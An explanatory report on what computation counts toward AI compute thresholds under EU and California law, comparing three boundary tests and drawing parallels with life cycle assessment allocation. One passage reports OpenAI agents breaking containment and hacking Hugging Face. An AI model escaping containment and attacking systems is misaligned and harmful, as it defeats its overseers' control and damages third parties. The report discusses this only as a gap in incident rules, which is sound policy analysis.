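# What to Count Toward AI Compute Thresholds: Boundary Rules and Lessons from Life Cycle and Emissions Accounting

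## What compute thresholds are and why the boundary matters

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law presumes that an AI model needs more oversight. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Union sets thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 23 or 25 zeros), and California sets one at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents to the authorities.

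Calculating a model's total compute is harder than comparing that total with a threshold, because developers use computation at many stages of building a model, including the main training run, later rounds of training, failed runs, and the use of older models to generate training data for the new one. A boundary rule determines which of these count, and two reasonable rules can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Environmental accountants have argued over similar questions for decades, such as how much of a dairy farm's emissions to attribute to milk and how much to beef.

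### How computation goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

The first and longest run, on a broad mass of text, is pre-training. Post-training is the further training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training favours whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company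 that makes the Claude models.)

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its parameters. One answer takes very little compute, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to a law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

The same article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. People often confuse the two. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, describes the unit in these thresholds as operations per second. The thresholds for models are set in total operations, so a slow computer can reach any of them if it runs long enough.

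For pre-training there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those active parameters go into the formula. For a model with 50 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × (5×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 4.5×10^24 FLOP, a little under half of the EU's upper threshold. The formula leaves out some operations, notably part of the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts, so it gives the approximate size of a run, not an exact count.

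Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. The example model would need about 24,000 chip-weeks at that rate, and more in practice, since chips rarely sustain their top speed.

Neither method determines which runs to include. Heim and Koessler and the law-journal article both found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. According to the article, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

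### The lines in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first threshold of this kind. It required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but CSIS traces the high training thresholds in later American bills back to it.

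| Line | Law | What the line marks | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, through the Commission's guidelines | A general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with presumed "systemic risk" | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
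| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | A "frontier model" | A transparency report at release, reports of critical safety incidents |
| 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | California's SB 53 | A "large frontier developer" | All of the above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

The lower European threshold is an indicative criterion from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written for duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under this criterion, a model above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video will normally count as general-purpose. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is firmer because the AI Act itself sets it.

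AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. Because intended use counts, someone has to forecast the total before the run is over, and a boundary rule that depends on facts known only afterwards would fit this definition badly. Once a developer is covered, it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

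The revenue test works separately from the compute threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold from the bill.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10^26 threshold.

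The rules may soon change further. SB 53 obliges California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and simply that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises broader proposals that the state published on 18 November 2026: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. The same week, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Representative Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation. Neither the state proposals nor the federal bill is law yet.

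### What the number stands for

Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for something else they care about. Disagreements about the boundary are often disagreements about what that number is a proxy for.

Compute thresholds are usually justified by the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls quite smoothly as the computation used in pre-training increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. The law-journal article cites the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its predecessors could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

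If a compute threshold is meant to track capability, the count should include all compute that makes the model more capable. But Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that re-measuring a model each time somebody fine-tunes it is impractical, and that fine-tuning is too small to matter. By their figures, it usually takes around 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, so the argument about size has weakened the most since then.

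According to the same paper, post-training improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a developer uses an extra 1 per cent of compute and gets the benefit of a fivefold larger run. The count would miss nearly all of that gain even if it included the extra 1 per cent. For effective techniques that use so little compute, no boundary rule makes the count a good measure of capability. This is an inference from the paper's figures, not a conclusion stated in the paper.

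Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm, since harm also depends on who uses a model and how many people rely on it. They suggest that regulators might combine training compute with the number of users. Anyone using compute to estimate risk therefore has a reason to consider inference after release, which a count meant to estimate capability would leave out.

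They propose using a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators and developers should examine. Closer evaluation would then determine what safeguards each model needs. A first filter can be rough, but missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model may get no official scrutiny, while the harmless one only creates some paperwork and testing for its developer.

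Training compute also indicates a developer's resources. Training at this scale costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities, small firms and individual researchers. The legislative findings in SB 53 give "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim.

Measuring a developer's resources can require a different boundary from measuring a model's capability. If a university group downloads a model that somebody else trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^21, the result is about as capable as the original, so a count aimed at capability should include all the training. A count aimed at resources should include only the 10^21 FLOP that the group paid for. Failed runs belong in a count of resources because they cost money, even though they add nothing directly to the finished model. California partly separates the two purposes by testing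 revenue directly, so its compute threshold can serve more as a measure of capability. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has no accompanying revenue test.

### How close current models lie to the lines

The choice of what to count would matter little if models were far from the thresholds, or passed them so quickly that differences in measurement had little effect. Heim and Koessler made a version of the second argument in 2024. They did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold disagreement amounts to six months of growth.

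A disclosure from Anthropic makes this harder to rely on. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some had used considerably less. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds his explanation that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms and not just from more computation.

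McCandlish published no figures for individual models and no accounting method. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points to a follow-up post in which McCandlish reportedly clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That clarification does not establish whether the figure also includes synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs, the items on which boundary rules differ most.

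"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in that discussion, thinks the statement could still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. He had earlier guessed 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 series, and now thinks some Opus models fall below 10^26. If a close outside observer can be off by a factor of three or more, regulators cannot rely on public estimates to determine which models are covered.

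McCandlish's statement seems reliable enough about orders of magnitude, but it cannot show where any particular model falls. It makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. However, IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in disclosing it, and that he used it to support a lower US threshold, which would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models.

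He also argued that reliance on 10^26 had kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The compute threshold may not be the whole explanation. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute, two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one involving more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage. A hack that did much less harm than that could fall outside most of the definition regardless of the model's training compute.

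Still, if leading models can stay under 10^26 operations for a year, the boundary can determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. For example, if a developer counts 8×10^25 operations for a model, a wider rule that adds 3×10^25 would put it over the threshold. In California, this matters even for a company that has other models above the threshold, because the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to each frontier model separately.

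The example model from earlier shows the same thing at the European line of 10^25 FLOP. Its pre-training took 4.5×10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer then used 2×10^24 on reinforcement learning, and had earlier used 4×10^24 running another model to write private training data. Counting the reinforcement learning brings the total to 6.5×10^24, which is still below the line. Counting the synthetic data as well brings it to 1.05×10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the model that wrote the data had taken 2×10^26 to train, a rule that counted all of that compute toward the new model would put it over California's line too, although the new model would be unchanged.

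## Three general tests for what counts

A list that rules each activity in or out goes stale as developers invent new training methods. Researchers and regulators have therefore looked for general tests that can sort any activity, including ones that do not exist yet. Three matter most:

- The **parameter-update test** counts computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that makes training inputs specific to the model's current state.
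- The **contribution test** counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.
- The **whole-project test** counts everything the developer spent on the project that produced the model.

All three concern making a model and leave out the later work of answering users. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found that none of the threshold regimes it compared attaches duties to that work.

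The example model from the previous section shows how much the tests differ. In the table, the "teacher" is the model that generated the example model's private training data. The example now also includes 3×10^25 FLOP of experiments, from which the staff learned how to train the model but which left nothing in its parameters. We assume that the same developer trained the teacher and never released it.

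| Computation | FLOP | Parameter-update test | Contribution test, with the Commission's exclusions | Whole-project test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.5×10^24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing private synthetic data | 4×10^24 | no | yes | yes |
| Training the teacher | 2×10^26 | no | no | yes |
| Experiments | 3×10^25 | no | no | yes |
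| **Total** | | **6.5×10^24** | **1.05×10^25** | **2.4×10^26** |

The model falls below the EU's 10^25 threshold under the parameter-update test and exceeds it by 5 per cent under the contribution test. Under the whole-project test, it also exceeds California's 10^26 threshold. The whole-project total is 37 times the parameter-update total.

### Counting what updates the parameters

The parameter-update test comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), whose *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They presume that all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the deployed model counts. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

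1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

A yes to either question brings the computation into the count.

The question about inputs can matter far more than the one about updates. The study uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it spent about 5.4×10^13 FLOP searching through continuations, and then about 10^11 learning from the result. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of this compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced suited the program at its current level of play and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The same reasoning applies to the answers that a language model produces during reinforcement learning,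 so the example model's 2×10^24 FLOP counts in full.

For text that another model wrote beforehand, the answer to both questions is no. The study illustrates this with Tülu 405B, an open language model whose developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. A pool of models wrote answers to a set of prompts, a strong model such as GPT-4o graded them, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. Anyone could use those pairs to train another model, so none of that work counts. Next, a frozen copy of Tülu calculated how likely it was to give each answer. Those probabilities are useless for any other model, so this step counts, as does the training that followed. These two steps took about 5×10^20 FLOP, compared with 4×10^25 for the original training.

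Erben and colleagues treat reusable synthetic data like a dataset that people compiled. They argue that an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a finished dataset a model wrote, and that a firm that buys such data should get the same count as one that makes its own. The compute behind each example also varies widely, since a developer might generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly objects that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up whole in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute behind the part that does is "technically infeasible". Erben and colleagues also leave out abandoned runs because they see them as adding to the field's general knowledge rather than to one model.

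To limit paperwork, the study adds an exemption. Operations that together use less than 20 per cent of total training compute need no detailed tracking, and the developer only has to certify that they stay under that share. The regulator can still require the developer to count a particular technique if it looks risky. The 20 per cent figure is based on measurement error. The two standard ways of estimating a training run's compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and taking a mean of the two leaves a discrepancy of about 18 per cent, which the study rounds up to 20. In the example, reinforcement learning makes up 31 per cent of the 6.5×10^24 total, so the developer has to track it.

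It is not entirely clear whether operations under the 20 per cent limit are excluded from the total or only from the itemised records, and the difference matters near a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 2×10^24 on various smaller steps, which make up 18 per cent of the whole. The total is 1.1×10^25 with the smaller steps and 9×10^24 without them. If such operations are excluded from the total, a developer could use up to 1.25×10^25 FLOP and still report less than 10^25. The regulator can demand a fuller count, but it would first have to know that there was something to ask about.

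Erben and colleagues want the count to serve as a proxy for capability, and in particular to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 for the same reason. Their test's reliance on reusability is its weak point for this purpose, because whether a dataset could also train another model doesn't affect how much it improved this one. The example developer spent almost as much on synthetic data as on pre-training, presumably because it expected the data to produce a better model.

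The study's answer is that nobody can convert such an improvement into a number of operations. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't make the narrow total a better guide to capability. The narrow total does offer consistency, since two firms with the same training run should report about the same number. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much work happens outside the count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, and developers have since come to rely heavily on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), synthetic data and reasoning training. Leaving out a few per cent did little harm then, but in the example, the synthetic data alone is 38 per cent of the total under the contribution test.

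The study also concedes a legal problem. The AI Act's own preamble names synthetic data generation as something to count.

### Counting what contributed to capabilities

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, a paragraph of the preamble that helps interpret the articles, explains that this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

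The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the 10^23 criterion, turns the recital into a general rule that developers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission chose a general rule because it did not think a complete list was feasible, given how much training methods vary and how fast they change.

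The recital differs slightly from the Commission's rule because it depends on what an activity was intended to do rather than what it did. A failed attempt to generate useful training data was meant to improve the model but contributed nothing, so a literal reading of the recital would include it and the Commission's rule would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the act means. But the Commission's reading carries most weight for now, because the Commission enforces these duties and has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026.

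The Commission uses the broad count to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For other models, it defines training compute as the amount directly contributing to parameter updates, the same phrase Erben and colleagues use. The EU has in effect adopted a narrow test for its lower threshold and a broad one for its upper threshold.

The broad count includes all the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Counting synthetic data this way puts the example model over the threshold.

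The Commission then lists computation that developers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- research and failed experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
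- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

Diagnostic work and recomputation fit the general rule, since neither makes the model more capable. The other four exclusions depart from it. A teacher's training contributes to what the student can do, and a reward model shapes what the trained model learns. The Commission itself acknowledges that research experiments contribute to capabilities. Public synthetic data may improve a model just as much as private data. The Commission gives a practical reason for excluding public synthetic data, that it may be indistinguishable from other public data, but gives none for excluding parent models or auxiliary models.

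These departures affect the example's total more than anything else does. Applied literally, the general rule would count the teacher and any experiments that taught the staff something useful, for a total of up to 2.4×10^26. With the exclusions, the total is 1.05×10^25. A developer who read only the general rule could therefore overcount by a factor of more than 20. The Commission also says that the list may change as technology evolves, so a model's status could change without new training or legislation.

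An earlier draft, in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), was more consistent. It counted activities that were part of training or "directly feeding into" it, and left out research, prototyping, small test runs and the tuning of training settings. The example model comes to 1.05×10^25 under the draft too, and the exclusion of research follows from the rule instead of contradicting it. By July the Commission had widened the rule, then used exceptions to exclude much of what this added. One advantage of the wider rule is that a new technique not on the list counts by default, even if it does not feed directly into training. This defence is an inference, and the Commission does not offer it.

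A contribution test without such exceptions is possible in theory. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, describes one in an appendix. The test starts from the "compute causal graph", which is every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. If an input came from another AI model, the test also traces back through that model's training, stopping only where a human has significantly changed the input. The example model's teacher would count in full. The experiments probably would not count, since only human decisions connect them to the model, which would leave a total of about 2.1×10^26.

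This definition has no obvious gaps, but it seems very hard to apply to ordinary training data. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot-generated text. Unless a person had substantially rewritten that text, a university training a small model on recent web pages would have to count the training compute of every large model that generated some of it. Given this result, the Commission's exclusion of public synthetic data seems much more sensible, even though it breaks the Commission's own rule.

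The broad count also creates a timing problem. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the European Commission's draft, officials expected developers to estimate pre-training compute before starting, and to keep monitoring afterwards if the estimate was below the threshold. The count for the example model would be 8.5×10^24 FLOP at the end of pre-training, including the synthetic data, and would cross 10^25 three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning. A developer that had planned that stage in advance would know much earlier that the model would cross the threshold, but one that decided on more reinforcement learning after seeing early results might not. The final count would exceed the threshold by 5 per cent, which is well within the 30 per cent error that the final guidelines allow.

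The accounting is easier for a model far from the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, itemises training stage by stage using the Commission's version of the hardware estimate. The larger Thomson model comes to 4.6×10^23 FLOP, mostly from continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning. If every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would still have been only 7.1×10^23 FLOP. For a smaller predecessor, the developers even listed a trial of about 5×10^18 FLOP. Itemised records are therefore feasible for stages that a developer runs itself, but they are harder to produce for data that somebody else generated.

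### Counting what the project spent

The whole-project test is partly a reaction to a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers. The brief proposes leaving out discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". It also leaves out recomputation because this saves memory without adding capability. When a product combines several models, the brief adds their compute together only if the developer trained them jointly, at least in part, so a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would count as two models. The brief does not mention synthetic data.

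The Forum would also have developers report only the best version of a foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months, if several versions exceed a threshold. It argues that fully assessing every version would cost a great deal and reveal little more.

Critics of the brief argue that its exclusions are loopholes, because a developer could arrange its work so that large parts fall outside the count. They would include the whole development process, except for open resources that existed before the project began, such as a published dataset or a freely downloadable model. Their definition of a developer can cover several legal entities in a formal partnership, so a firm could not shrink its total by handing a stage of the work to a partner. They accept reasonable estimates but want itemised reports, and they favour separate thresholds for compute and for money.

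A whole project can use much more computation than its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence that emerged when the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Most of the spending goes on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release. In the example, the parameter-update test counts less than 3 per cent of the project's total computation, while the teacher alone accounts for 83 per cent.

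A broad total suits a threshold meant to identify developers with large resources. It also partly measures capability, since developers use experiments to find the methods that make the final run work. If a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, counting too much is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous model. But overcounting brings in more models, and even on their own narrow count, Erben and colleagues think the EU's 10^25 line already catches too many for regulators to evaluate properly.

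The exception for open resources weakens the test by its own standard. If another company had trained the teacher and published it before the project began, the teacher's 2×10^26 FLOP would not count. The total would fall to 4.05×10^25, below California's threshold, even though the student model would be just as capable. The exception makes sense if the aim is to measure how much compute the developer itself used, and it protects university groups that build on free models, but it makes less sense if the aim is to close every route by which a capable model could stay under the threshold.

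The harder problem is deciding where a project begins and ends. A company may have trained the teacher as a product and only later used it to write data for a smaller model. The company's experiments may have informed half a dozen models. The example counts the teacher's full compute toward one student. If the developer had made five students from the same teacher and counted its full compute toward each, the five totals would together include 10^27 FLOP for a training run that took 2×10^26. If the developer instead divided the teacher's compute equally among the five, 4×10^25 FLOP would count toward each. With the other items unchanged, the example model would then total about 8×10^25 FLOP and fall below California's threshold again.

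## How life cycle assessment draws boundaries and divides shared burdens

Dividing a teacher model's compute among its students is the same kind of problem as dividing the emissions of a soybean crop between cooking oil and animal feed. Practitioners of life cycle assessment add up what a product takes from the environment and releases into it, from raw materials to final disposal. They must decide how far back to trace the supply chain and what to do when one process makes several products.

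The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published its basic rules for life cycle assessment in 1996 and reorganised them, largely unchanged, in 2006, according to *Has ISO 14040/44 failed its role as a standard for LCA?* (Weidema, 2014). ISO 14040 now covers the principles and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements. India adopted ISO 14044 word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management — Life Cycle Assessment — Requirements and Guidelines* (2009).

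### Function, boundary and cut-off

A life cycle assessment starts from a functional unit, a defined amount of service to which practitioners relate all the burdens. Suppose one paint causes 2 kg of emissions per litre and lasts five years, while another causes 3 kg per litre and lasts ten. If each coat takes one litre, keeping a wall painted for ten years causes 4 kg of emissions with the first paint and 3 kg with the second, even though the first has lower emissions per litre. ISO 14044 allows comparisons only between systems that perform the same function, measured in the same functional unit.

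The system boundary determines which processes the assessment includes. Practitioners draw a flow chart, make a first estimate from whatever data they have, test how much each process affects the result, and then redraw the boundary. They may omit something only if leaving it out does not significantly change the study's overall conclusions, and they must explain each omission.

Supply chains have no natural end, so practitioners also need cut-off criteria, which set how small a contribution must be before they can ignore it. ISO 14044 lists mass, energy and environmental significance as measures of size. Using mass alone is risky because a few grams of a toxic chemical can matter more than a tonne of gravel. Practitioners choose the cut-off percentage, but the standard applies it to inputs cumulatively, so they can't leave out a large burden by splitting it into many small ones.

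Sustainable Solutions Corporation's *Life Cycle Assessment of U.S. Soybeans, Soybean Meal, and Soy Oil* (2024), which two American soybean industry bodies commissioned, uses typical cut-off limits. It allows a process to be left out if it contributes less than 1 per cent, provided that everything left out totals no more than 5 per cent. It sets a stricter limit for hazardous substances without inventory data. Any such substance that makes up more than 0.1 per cent of the product's mass must at least appear in the list of inputs.

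They also left out the manufacture of machinery and buildings, and all human labour. They excluded machinery because earlier work had generally found its effects to be minor, and labour because nobody could feasibly collect the data and separate people's work on soybeans from the rest of their lives. Unlike the reason for excluding machinery, the reason for excluding labour would hold even if the burden were large.

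### How much a cut-off can miss

Life cycle assessments miss part of a product's burden when they cut the supply chain short. *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) calls this a truncation error and estimates that it varies by product and can be around 50 per cent, even though a 5 per cent limit suggests that an assessment captures at least 95 per cent of the burden.

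A hypothetical case shows how small omissions can add up. Suppose a factory emits 1 tonne, its direct suppliers emit 0.7 tonnes on its behalf, their suppliers emit 0.49, and so on, with each round adding 70 per cent of the one before. The whole chain emits 3.33 tonnes. A study that stops at the direct suppliers counts 1.7 tonnes and misses almost half. If a hundred firms share the next round equally, each contributes about 0.15 per cent of the total, well below a 1 per cent cut-off. The cumulative limit should prevent a study from leaving them all out, but practitioners can only apply it to suppliers they have identified. They would also need to know the total to confirm that the omissions come to less than 5 per cent, and the total is what they set out to measure.

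Lenzen's remedy was to add input-output analysis, which uses national tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. The tables cover every tier of suppliers, but they treat an industry's products as alike, so a specialist chemical gets the chemical industry's average emissions. A hybrid study uses specific data for the processes it can trace and the tables for the rest.

Later researchers have disputed both the size of the error and the remedy. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation error estimates in process life cycle assessment using input-output analysis*, ran different estimation methods on the same data and found that the choice of method significantly changed the estimated error. Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that the averaging in hybrid studies could cancel out the benefit of completeness. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate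 results* replied that their model economy was unrealistic, and that truncation causes more error than averaging in a more realistic one. Lenzen's 50 per cent is therefore best read as showing how large the gap can get. Ward and colleagues also found that making cut-off criteria stricter did little to reduce the error, which may be of more practical use.

### Dividing a shared process

Many processes make several products at once. ISO 14044 sets an order of preference for handling them:

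1. Avoid dividing the burden, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product, or by expanding the system to include what the other products do.
2. If that is impossible, divide the burden by the underlying physical relationships, meaning how inputs and emissions change when the amount of each product changes.
3. If physical relationships cannot settle it, divide by some other relationship, such as the products' prices.

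A factory that bottles milk and juice on separate lines can meter each line. A plant that burns fuel to make both heat and electricity can't separate them this way, but its operators can expand the system. They count all of the plant's emissions, subtract what another power station would have emitted to make the same electricity, and assign the remainder to the heat. For a lorry carrying two kinds of goods, emissions can be divided on a physical basis, according to the fuel each load requires.

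The shares have to add up to the burden of the whole process, whatever method is used. When several methods seem applicable, practitioners have to show how the result would change if they had chosen a different one.

ISO's amendment *Environmental management — Life cycle assessment — Requirements and guidelines* (2020) states that allocation methods reflect value choices, "intentionally or unintentionally". It also limits the second step to cases where a producer can vary the amounts of the products independently. The British standards body BSI (2020) includes its experts' warning that the amendment's new annex may not agree with the main text.

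Soybeans show what is at stake. Processors crush the beans into about 20 per cent oil and 80 per cent meal, which goes mostly into animal feed. They cannot choose to make much more oil and less meal from the same beans, so on the amendment's narrow reading there is no physical relationship to use, and even a division by weight belongs to the third step. Sustainable Solutions Corporation used weight for its main result, then tested energy content and price:

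| Basis of division | Oil's share | Meal's share | Emissions per kg of oil | Emissions per kg of meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20% | 80% | 0.48 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Energy content | 33% | 67% | 0.79 kg | 0.40 kg |
| Price | 41% | 59% | 0.98 kg | 0.35 kg |

Emissions are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The study gives the percentages and the 0.48 kg, and the other emissions figures are calculated from them. The emissions attributed to a kilogram of oil double even though nothing changes on the farm or in the factory from one row to the next.

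Weight is a stable basis for dividing emissions and is easy to check. Energy content makes sense if the oil will become fuel. Price reflects why farmers grow the crop, but a rise in the oil price would shift emissions from meal to oil without any physical change. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* describes simple physical measures such as mass as generally discredited for lack of justification, except as a stand-in for revenue in some non-comparative studies.

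The soybean study's stated reason for dividing burdens by mass was consistency with earlier studies. It lists as a limitation for European use that European rules for animal feed recommend dividing by price. The industry bodies wanted the study partly for competitive positioning, but the choice of mass does not clearly serve their interests, because it assigns less of the burden to oil and more to meal, and their members sell both. The study also does not use mass throughout, because some of its background data come from databases that divide burdens by energy or price.

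Practitioners often use the last step in ISO's order of preference. *Construction cost of plant compounds provides a physical relationship for co-product allocation* surveyed 24 studies of plant products in animal feed from 2000 to 2013, and 19 of them divided burdens by price. Weidema also describes a growing number of national and European guidelines that interpret the ISO standards differently.

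ISO 14044 states that it is not meant for regulatory purposes, and a regulator who wants to use life cycle results has to narrow these choices. The EU did this for biofuels by prescribing a method and publishing default values. According to the German oilseed association UFOP, when the default value for soy biodiesel missed the required 35 per cent saving in greenhouse gases, the United Soybean Board commissioned a new calculation that used the EU's method with recent American data. The new data may well have been better, but producers whose default value was well above 35 per cent had much less reason to pay for a new study.

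### What share, or what changes

Many arguments over allocation stem from disagreement about what the result should measure. Attributional assessment estimates the share of existing burdens that belongs to a product. Consequential assessment estimates how total burdens would change if people made more of it. Ekvall (2000), in *Review of the Allocation Procedure in ISO 14041*, took the consequential side and argued that ISO should revise its order of preference among methods according to the information each provides. He considered system expansion useful when a decision changes the other products' effects elsewhere.

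The two approaches can give opposite answers, as they have for biofuels. An attributional study of corn ethanol adds up the emissions from farming the corn, making the fuel and transporting it. But if distilleries buy corn that people or animals would otherwise have eaten, corn prices rise, and farmers somewhere plough up grassland or forest to grow more, which releases carbon from soil and plants. The new field may be on another continent and never supply a distillery, so it falls outside the study's boundary.

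In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues quantified this effect in the journal *Science*. Earlier studies had estimated that corn ethanol produced about 20 per cent lower emissions than petrol. Searchinger's team estimated that it would nearly double emissions over 30 years once land-use change was included. Their estimate relied on a model of how farmers around the world would respond to higher prices, and critics could dispute many of its assumptions.

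In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) studied what happened after the United States required fuel companies to use more biofuel. They combined statistical analysis of prices with observations of land use and models of soil and crops. They estimated that the policy had raised corn prices by 30 per cent and expanded total cropland by 2.1 million hectares, or 2.4 per cent, between 2008 and 2016. They concluded that, even without counting land-use change abroad, corn ethanol was at least as carbon-intensive as petrol and probably at least 24 per cent more so.

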